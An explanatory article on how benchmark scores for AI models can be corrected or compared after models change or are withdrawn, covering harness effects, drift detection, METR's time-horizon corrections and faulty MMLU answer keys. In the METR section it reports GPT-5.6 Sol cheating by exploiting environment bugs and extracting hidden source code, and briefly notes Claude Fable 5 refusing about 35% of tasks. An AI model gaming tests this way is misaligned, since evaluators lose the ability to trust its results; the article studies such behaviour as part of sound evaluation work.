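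Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, replied that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the model had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. He attributed most of that difference to a single fabrication, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs. The model therefore accounts for about 2 points of the fall, and the 24 added tasks account for nearly all the rest. If every task counts equally, the model averaged about 64% on the new tasks, so they were harder for it. This split is approximate because Okoth gives both 83.3% and 87.6% for the earlier six-task run and does not explain the discrepancy. The drop in rank is meaningful only if the other models were scored on the same 30 tasks.

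Calcraft refuted BridgeMind's evidence, but the shared tasks don't show that the model was unchanged, because a moderate decline could easily go undetected in six tasks, each run once. Claude Code users had in fact experienced such a decline. Apart from the changes to default effort described earlier, Anthropic introduced a bug on 26 March. The software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's absence. Instead, it did so at every later turn of the session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

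Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. The instruction to write shorter messages also passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed the harm. A benchmark that finds no change is weak evidence against users' complaints unless it covers the product and conditions they describe. The changes would not have affected BridgeBench if BridgeMind used the model through the API, but Okoth does not report how BridgeMind accessed it.

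Okoth also cites an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, which found that the depth of the model's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. Anthropic did not lower the default effort until 4 March, so that change cannot explain the drop. However, the logs record whatever users happened to be doing, and the mix of work may have changed along with the model.

### How much do settings, harnesses and hosts matter?

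Several things usually differ between an old score and a new one, so it helps to know how much each can change the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has measured or collected several of these effect sizes. The range for hosting companies below is read from Epoch AI's chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

| What differed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
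|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on the same test | Up to 15 points |
| API format | MiniMax's model on tau-bench, which simulates customer service | 23 points, by the company's own account |
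| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | About 80% to below 40% |

The 6-point spread in the first row is no larger than the variation Epoch AI saw when it repeated the test with the same software, so a drop of that size may be noise rather than the effect of a reworded prompt.

The hosting effect applies mainly to open-weight models, which many companies offer. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others rejected excess requests. Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then counted an error as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do in its published results. The lowest scores therefore partly measure how often the service failed. In one case the reasoning effort setting did not reach the host, and gpt-oss performed equally well at low, medium and high effort. A tester who knew only that setting would have unknowingly reported the wrong test conditions.

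Epoch AI also found that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, and it says the bugs that accompany new releases are usually fixed over time. An open-weight model's score can therefore rise in the weeks after release even though its weights stay the same. This makes the earliest independent scores, which attract the most attention, some of the least reliable.

The harness has an even larger effect on GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

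The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, since the 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". With both harnesses set to "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At "low", they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The gap between harnesses was about 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low", so no single correction could convert scores from one harness to the other.

Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points separate the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 separate Astra's scores in the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Neither of Astra's scores is a measurement error. ARC Prize says it uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal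 conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its own maker's tools. It will publish both kinds of score, with labels.

Sometimes readers can't tell which of these factors changed. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version, the harness and the run. That could explain the change in the hallucination rate, but the ExploitBench score doubled because of the reasoning level.

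Independent testers have also had to deal with the mixture of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answers mentioned earlier. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log.

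### The same test over 18 months

Repeating a fixed test removes most of these complications. For *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave OpenAI's models the same materials-science problems, with the same prompts, over 18 months. The models had to predict a compound's band gap, a property that largely determines how well it conducts electricity. The typical size of a model's errors deviated from its own average over the period by at most 9% for GPT-4, 13% for fine-tuned GPT models, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

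These are percentages of the average error, so the 43% does not mean that GPT-4o lost 43 points of accuracy. Venugopal and colleagues trace that deviation to 20 November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model behind the name they were using. The three smaller deviations are harder to interpret. At every evaluation, the researchers put each problem to a model ten times and kept the most common answer, which reduces the noise. But they do not report how much two complete evaluations on the same day differ, and without that baseline a deviation of 9% could be ordinary randomness. They mention both hidden updates and randomness as possible causes.

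### Detecting a change from the outside

Outsiders who suspect that a provider has changed a model without renaming it can compare its answers from before and after the suspected change. Individual answers often reveal more than the overall score. Chen and colleagues found that 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers on the US medical licensing exam changed between March and June 2023, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8% because the corrected mistakes almost offset the new ones.

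Comparing two versions of a model requires a baseline, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, which is more than randomness alone could plausibly explain.

A tester who collects many answers to the same prompt on different dates can compare their distributions. Suppose the tester asks a model 200 times in March to name a river, and it answers "Nile" 120 times, "Amazon" 60 times and something else 20 times. In June the counts are 90, 84 and 26. Every answer is acceptable, so the shift would not affect an accuracy score. To check whether chance could explain the shift, the tester pools the 400 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and measures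 how much the groups differ. Over thousands of random splits, only about 1% produce a difference as large as the real one, so the model has probably changed.

The tester must choose how often to risk a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons of an unchanged model will indicate a change. Someone who checked a service every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so they would need either a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm each finding.

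The opposite risk is missing a real change, which matters most for rare safety failures. Kaplan imagines a study that reports a rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. Many safety tests have only a few hundred prompts, but a tester would need roughly 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size at the 5% significance level.

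Kaplan complains that no earlier study of drift in deployed models states how small a change it could have detected. His method borrows from the calibration of laboratory scales. He first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then alters the model by known amounts to see how large a change must be for the test to detect it. When the test finds no change, he calculates how large a change it could have missed. He wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings, which are so similar that he counts them as one question when calculating margins of error.

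Kaplan tried this on two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after fine-tuning them on medical advice, a varying share of which was subtly harmful. The test found no difference between two samples of an unaltered model, and it could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' variability rather than from the AI judge that marked the answers, so extra questions would improve precision more than a better judge. An average across all the questions would have missed the shift because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

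His most important result for comparing old and new scores is that harmful training showed up less in Qwen's answers when reasoning was switched on. With reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable effect even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the change emerged only at 90%. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A provider that lowers a default effort setting could therefore expose a change in the weights that had gone unnoticed for months. A tester would see a sudden decline and might date the change to the wrong update.

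These results come from deliberate fine-tuning, so they do not show how well the method would detect a provider's routine updates to a much larger closed model. The method may miss small changes entirely. Kaplan cites a claim by Parekh that training data with less than 7.5% harmful content leaves no visible trace in a model's output. Methods that examine a model's internal activity are more sensitive, but they require access to the weights. Epoch AI notes a similar limit for methods that detect reduced numerical precision in a hosted model. The tester needs a correctly installed local copy for comparison, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings that many hosts do not offer.

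A difference in the answers also does not show whether the weights or the software around them changed. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. That may be all that matters to a user, but someone correcting the earlier result can conclude from it only that today's service is no substitute for the one originally tested.

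All these methods need a sample from before the change. Stored answers from the original benchmark can serve as that sample, though one answer per task gives a much weaker comparison than ten.

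## What can be corrected without the model?

Many errors are in the scoring or the arithmetic, so a tester who kept the right records can fix them after the model is withdrawn. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its main series of results without running any new tests. The series includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had removed from its own services two weeks earlier.

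### METR's statistical correction

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model should succeed half the time. The test has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours, in some 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

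p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t to complete. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR intended to fit h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Tasks from large families get less weight.

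However, the software also subtracted β² from the quantity it was maximising, which favoured shallow curves over steep ones that fitted the results a little better. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice called regularisation, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. But METR had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and the penalty made all its curves slightly too shallow. METR fixed this by raising the weight on the data from 10 to 100,000, which left the penalty with no practical effect.

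A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose the model's results firmly establish that it solves two-thirds of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then longer than four hours, and a shallower curve falls to one half at a longer task length. If a weak model solves one-third of four-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is under four minutes, and a shallower curve makes it even shorter.

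| | Slope 0.7 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 10.8 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 12 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

METR describes the same pattern in its real results. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

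The 80% horizon is the length of task at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives β(log h − log t) = log 4, and therefore

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, almost exactly METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.7 gives about 1.7 hours. An error of 0.1 in the slope can therefore change the 80% horizon by about 40% even if the 50% horizon is right.

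The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to lower a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more than those of recent models.

Stored scores were enough for this correction because the mistake was made after testing. The calculation needs only each model's success rate on each task, the task lengths and the family sizes. METR fits each model's curve separately, so a missing model would not have delayed correcting the others. Outsiders can repeat the work because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code. Its update log lists the correction.

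### Errors and defensible choices

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. These differences are larger than the effect of the error, but METR did not replace its published figures with any of the alternatives.

The standard curve is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A few failures on very short tasks had made the original curve shallow, and removing them made it steeper.

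The result also depends on which tasks are included. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Without them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Capping the estimated length of every task at eight hours, in case the longest estimates are too high, would take another 10 to 15% off recent models' 50% horizons.

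METR's penalty was an error rather than a choice because the software departed from the intended method and METR could not justify the difference. This distinction doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Using a penalty could have been defensible. One of the eleven alternatives gives every model the same slope, which amounts to a very strong penalty for departing from the average slope, and this method best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

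A publisher should correct an error, but for a defensible choice it only needs to state the method and, ideally, show how much the alternatives would change the figure. A critic may think METR should use a common slope without believing that the published horizons are false. If METR adopted that method, it would have to recalculate the old models' horizons too, because otherwise readers would mistake a change of method for a change in ability. It could do this from the stored scores, even if the models no longer exist.

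### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can matter far more than the choice of curve. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

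| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its tasks take a person at most 30 hours, so the two higher figures are well outside the range the test covers.

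The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures is reasonable, because a model that reads the answer has not done the task. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs. Leaving them out avoids this assumption, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Stored records can establish the range of possible results, but to narrow it METR would need new runs in which the model could not cheat or did not try to. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so even those runs would take place under somewhat different conditions.

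Producing the three figures required someone to examine what the model did in each run, not only whether it passed. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them and decide whether to re-score them. If a better detection method appeared next year, METR could apply it to the stored transcripts, even if OpenAI had retired the model by then.

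### Re-marking with a corrected answer key

Re-marking is simplest for multiple-choice tests. MMLU, one of the best-known, covers 57 subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released on 1 December. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key.

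Experts reached a verdict on 63 of the 69 questions, and the answer key was wrong on all 63. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of them. Of the other two, the experts preferred a third option on one, and the other had no fully correct option. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. Net exports fall, but GDP stays the same because consumption rises by an equal amount. All twelve models gave this answer, but the key listed both as falling.

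The stored answers are enough to correct the twelve models' scores. Each model gains 61 marks, or about 1.1 points, and their order can't change because they all gave the same answers to these questions. A thirteenth model might have given the key's wrong answer to some of these questions, and would then lose marks while the others gained. Wrong keys are most likely to affect a ranking when models give different answers to the question. A search for questions where all the models agree on an answer other than the key's will miss these errors.

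Corrections to other tests have affected rankings to very different degrees, and a few questions can decide the order when strong models have almost the same score. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but rose to second place after the test's flawed questions were revised. In *From Small to Large*, a medical study from 2026, removing 125 doubtful questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two models that had been tied.

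### Agreement among models is not proof

Stored answers can help find faulty answer keys as well as correct them. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used them to check MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer from three models was the same and contradicted the key. The paper calls these only "candidates" for faulty keys, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with the 26 to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated.

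*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight models agreed on the answer to a medical question, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on one test and 22.3% on another. On a test of expert-level questions, the figure was 79%. Both papers presumably judged the answers by the published keys, so faulty keys may account for some of the apparent errors, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the 79%.

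The procedure in *From Small to Large* (2026) guards against some of these mistakes. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, answered each question before judging the published key and did not see the tested models' answers. The 612 questions included 60 on which all twelve models were marked correct, which matters because a wrong key can also give credit for wrong answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125.

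The study also looked at 94 questions that every model had missed, with at least eight choosing the same answer. The objection to the answer key held up in only 59 of them. Because the audit relied on models, it may have made some of the same mistakes as the models being tested. A publisher could reasonably use such an audit to decide which questions to send to human experts, but should be more cautious about changing a key on that basis alone.

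### A limit on the damage when the answers are lost

A reader who knows that certain answer keys were wrong, but has no record of the model's answers, can still calculate the largest possible effect on the score. On a test of n questions, changing one key can add or remove at most one correct answer, so changing k keys moves the score by at most k/n. For 63 wrong keys among 5,406 questions, the limit is about 1.2 percentage points. A model with a published score of 88% on those questions would score between 86.8% and 89.2% with the corrected keys.

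The gap between two models' scores can change by up to twice as much, or about 2.3 points here. This would happen if one model had given the old key's answer to all 63 questions and the other had given the new key's. The limit of k/n on a single score also holds if the publisher deletes the k faulty questions instead of correcting their keys. The score then changes by k/n times the difference between the model's success rates on the remaining and the deleted questions, and that difference can't be more than 1.

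A record of right and wrong marks narrows the range further. Suppose a model was marked right on 10 of the 63 questions, and each corrected key has one answer, different from the old one. The model must have given the old answer to those 10, so it loses 10 marks. It may gain up to 53 from the other questions. Its score changes by between −0.2 and +0.8 points. The model's full answers would give the exact change.

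The limit covers only known errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) analysed errors in the same test. Its expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison. The twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those, so the search missed the other 51, or 60%. Yue and Vance also found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not recorded. Counting all 114 known errors raises the limit from 1.2 points to 2.1.

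The true number is probably higher. If the search also caught only 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had not recorded, the 29 it caught would imply about 70 such errors. The total would then be nearly 160, and the limit about 2.9 points. This is a rough guess, since the errors the experts missed may be easier or harder for models to expose than those they found.

### Faults that a new key does not cover

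The k/n limit also assumes that the rest of the scoring stays the same. A marking program usually looks for a letter in the model's answer, and needs a fallback rule for answers without one. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) changed only this fallback rule and marked the same stored answers again. Accuracy changed by up to 22 percentage points, but not at all for three models that always gave a clear letter. A faulty fallback rule therefore penalises or favours particular models, so a comparison can be wrong even if every answer key is correct.

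The remedy is to mark the stored text again, using a better rule or a person or model that can interpret the answers. The paper used a model as the judge and compared it with a human marker on 130 answers from one test, and the two agreed almost perfectly. Re-marking works only if the tester saved the full text. If the tester kept only the letter that the program extracted, nobody can tell whether a blank came from a refusal, a rambling answer or a correct answer in an unexpected format.

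Re-marking can't repair a badly worded question. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes wrong keys and grading faults from ambiguous questions, which have several valid readings but a key that allows only one answer. Suppose a question asks "How many weeks are there in two months?" and offers 8 and 9 as options. A marker could accept both answers or delete the question, but the stored answer doesn't show how the model would have answered if the question had named the months. Similarly, the twelve models chose the least bad option on the MMLU question that had no fully correct one. Correcting the options would create a new question, and only a new run could show how the models would answer it.

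Deleting bad questions is still worthwhile because it stops them from distorting the score. However, the new score is for a smaller test, so the publisher should also report how many questions were removed.

### Checking a proof from an unreleased model

Some outputs contain all the evidence needed to check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

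Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found it, citing Scientific American. Either is plausible, since anyone with enough mathematical knowledge could have found the error by reading the manuscript, without the model, its settings or its harness.

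Checking a proof can still take a long time. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Even then, a person has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Human readers have to check the other results. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification in Lean.

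The release also included claims about the model that the proofs can't confirm. A correct proof shows that its theorem is true, but not how many attempts it took or how much people helped. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

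Outsiders also can't check the model's success rate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that roughly 4,000 problems were posed and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that is not necessarily the success rate, because a family may include several results and some of those are only partial solutions. Outsiders can correct individual successes, but they can't recalculate the rate without the problems that the model failed to solve, which Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish.

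Anyone can also run stored programs against a repaired checker. But the programs don't show whether the model wrote them in one attempt or the tester picked the best of twenty.

### What an evaluator must store

Each kind of record allows different corrections later.

| What the tester kept | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| The overall score and the number of tasks | Only a limit on the effect of known key errors |
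| A mark for every attempt at every task | New averages, margins of error and curve fits, and tighter limits |
| The full answers, the tasks exactly as shown, the key and the marking program | Re-marking with a new key or scoring rule |
| A complete transcript of each run, including tool use and error messages | A search for cheating, time-outs and harness faults |
| The snapshot, date, host, settings and harness version | A check for set-up mistakes, though fixing one may require a new run |

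Two public records of MMLU results show how the second row differs from the third. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* covers 71 models and 13,868 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. A researcher can use it to recalculate averages or to see which models fail on the same questions. But if the answer key changes, the marks don't show whether a model previously marked wrong had chosen the new correct answer. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) introduced a leaderboard that provides all the raw prompts and predictions, so a researcher can re-mark every answer.

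Testers should keep a record of every attempt, including failed and repeated ones. METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget (the amount of text it may process and produce), because a run that stops at the limit looks the same as an ordinary failure when only the scores are kept. If a model judged the answers, testers should also keep its instructions and its verdict on each answer, so that a person could review the verdicts if the judge is withdrawn before anyone questions them.

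Testers sometimes have good reason to keep their records private. METR publishes its scores but keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so outsiders can check its curve fitting but not most of its marking. If it released the tasks or full transcripts, later models could train on them, and the test would lose much of its value. In safety tests, some answers also contain dangerous instructions. In both cases, a tester could let an independent reviewer examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish the reviewer's conclusions.

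Contracts with developers can also restrict this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, and that it can freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that is now public. But OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. A tester who signs such an agreement should settle in advance which records it may keep after the model is withdrawn, and whether it may use them to publish a correction without the developer's consent.

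## What happens to old scores when the test is replaced?

A publisher can use stored answers to correct the scoring of an old test, but not to score tasks the model never attempted. If the publisher adds or rewrites tasks, it can run the new version on any model still in service, but a withdrawn model has only its score on the old version. The publisher must then decide whether to show old and new scores together, convert the old ones by some rule, or start a new series without them.

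### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its time-horizon test with a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, updated 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. The changed and removed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute.

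A withdrawn model's old results remain usable for about half of the new test. METR left 102 tasks unchanged, and for another 13 it changed only the estimate of how long people take. METR uses that estimate when it fits its curve, so those 13 need no new runs. The other 113 tasks are new or have a changed definition, and the model would have to attempt each of them unless only the scoring changed.

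METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the harness, and some models had been so far behind the leaders at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR does not say how many models it left out for each reason. It ran the new tasks on two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, before they were withdrawn, but it still used Vivaria for those runs.

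The table gives METR's old and new 50% time horizons, in minutes, for seven models, with confidence intervals in the last two columns. The figures are from January, before METR corrected its regularisation mistake in March.

| Model | Old test | New test | Change | Old interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
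| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. GPT-4 1106 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The other six models' estimates are within their old intervals, but this is not a very demanding check, because the intervals allow for the result METR might have got with an entirely different set of tasks, whereas the two versions of the test share most of the old tasks.

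### Separating the new harness from the new tasks

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both harnesses, so the effect of changing the tasks can be separated from the effect of changing the harness with the kind of decomposition used earlier for models and tests. The figures are again 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new tasks | Inspect, new tasks |
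|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The effect of the harness depends on the tasks. Moving o3 to the Inspect harness shortened its horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3 minutes on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about 4 minutes. The harness accounts for about 3 of those minutes if it changes first but only about 1 if the tasks change first, and the tasks account for the rest.

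METR also compared the harnesses task by task for five models on the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those three, yet its horizon rose by about a third with Inspect, from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes most of the differences between the old and new estimates to the tasks and to random noise, and a relatively small share to the harness.

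This helps with the two models that METR tested shortly before their withdrawal. They lack only a run of the new tasks in Inspect, and adding that run changed the horizon by 1 to 3 minutes for the three models in the table. Their Vivaria figures are therefore probably close to what Inspect would have given. If a provider announces a retirement when a tester has only a draft of a new test, the tester can get most of the benefit by running the draft at once, even if the harness is not final.

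### Can the missing scores be inferred?

METR had no such run for most of the models it left out. It could have tried to convert their old scores using the changes in the scores of the models it did re-test. This method can be checked on GPT-4 1106, a snapshot from November 2023, because METR measured it on both versions of the test. Suppose OpenAI had withdrawn it before the re-test, and someone had to estimate its new horizon from its old one of 8.5 minutes.

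| Basis for the estimate | Ratio of new to old | Estimated horizon of GPT-4 1106 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.55 | 13 minutes |
| Average of the five newer models | 1.23 | 10 minutes |
| GPT-4 0314 | 0.65 | 5.5 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 0.42 | 3.6 minutes |

The estimate based on the newer models is about three times too high. It moves the old score in the wrong direction, so leaving the score unchanged would have been more accurate. The estimate based on the older GPT-4 snapshot is much better and falls inside the interval METR reports for the measured value, but it was available only because METR had re-tested another weak model.

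Conversion works better among models of similar strength. Estimating each of the five newer models from the average ratio of the other four gives errors of 6% to 25%. These errors are small compared with METR's intervals, but conversion still doesn't always improve on the old figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives 71 minutes, which is further from the measured 60 than the original 56.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which could explain why no single ratio works. Suppose that, among tasks that take humans the same amount of time, the new short tasks are harder for models than the old ones and the new long tasks are easier. The change would then lower the horizons of weak models, which depend mainly on short tasks, and raise those of strong models. This would produce the pattern in METR's results, but METR has not shown that it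 happened.

### What a link between two tests assumes

Converting scores in this way links the tests through the models that were run on both, and assumes that the change of test affects the missing model as it affected them. This assumption is most plausible if the missing model's old score falls within the range of theirs and it responds to the harness as they do. GPT-4 1106 was far weaker than the five newer models, so applying their average to it meant extrapolating well outside the range of their scores.

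The alternative is to link the tests through shared tasks. Suppose the owners of the invented 400-task programming test keep 200 tasks and replace the rest. Heron 2, now withdrawn, had solved 160 of the kept tasks. A newer model, Heron 3, also solves 160 of those, and 120 of the replacements. One might guess that Heron 2 would also have solved about 120 of the replacements, for a score of 280 out of 400, or 70%.

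That guess assumes that models with equal scores on the kept tasks would also have equal scores on the new ones. It would be too high if the new tasks are longer and Heron 2 loses track of long tasks sooner than Heron 3. It might be too low if Heron 3 was trained on the kept tasks, because its score of 160 would overstate its ability. The kept tasks must also be the same in both versions, including their wording and scoring.

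Either kind of link requires the two versions to measure nearly the same thing. METR acknowledges "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" and considers the better tasks worth it. That seems reasonable for its purposes, but the change limits how precisely anyone can convert an old horizon into a new one.

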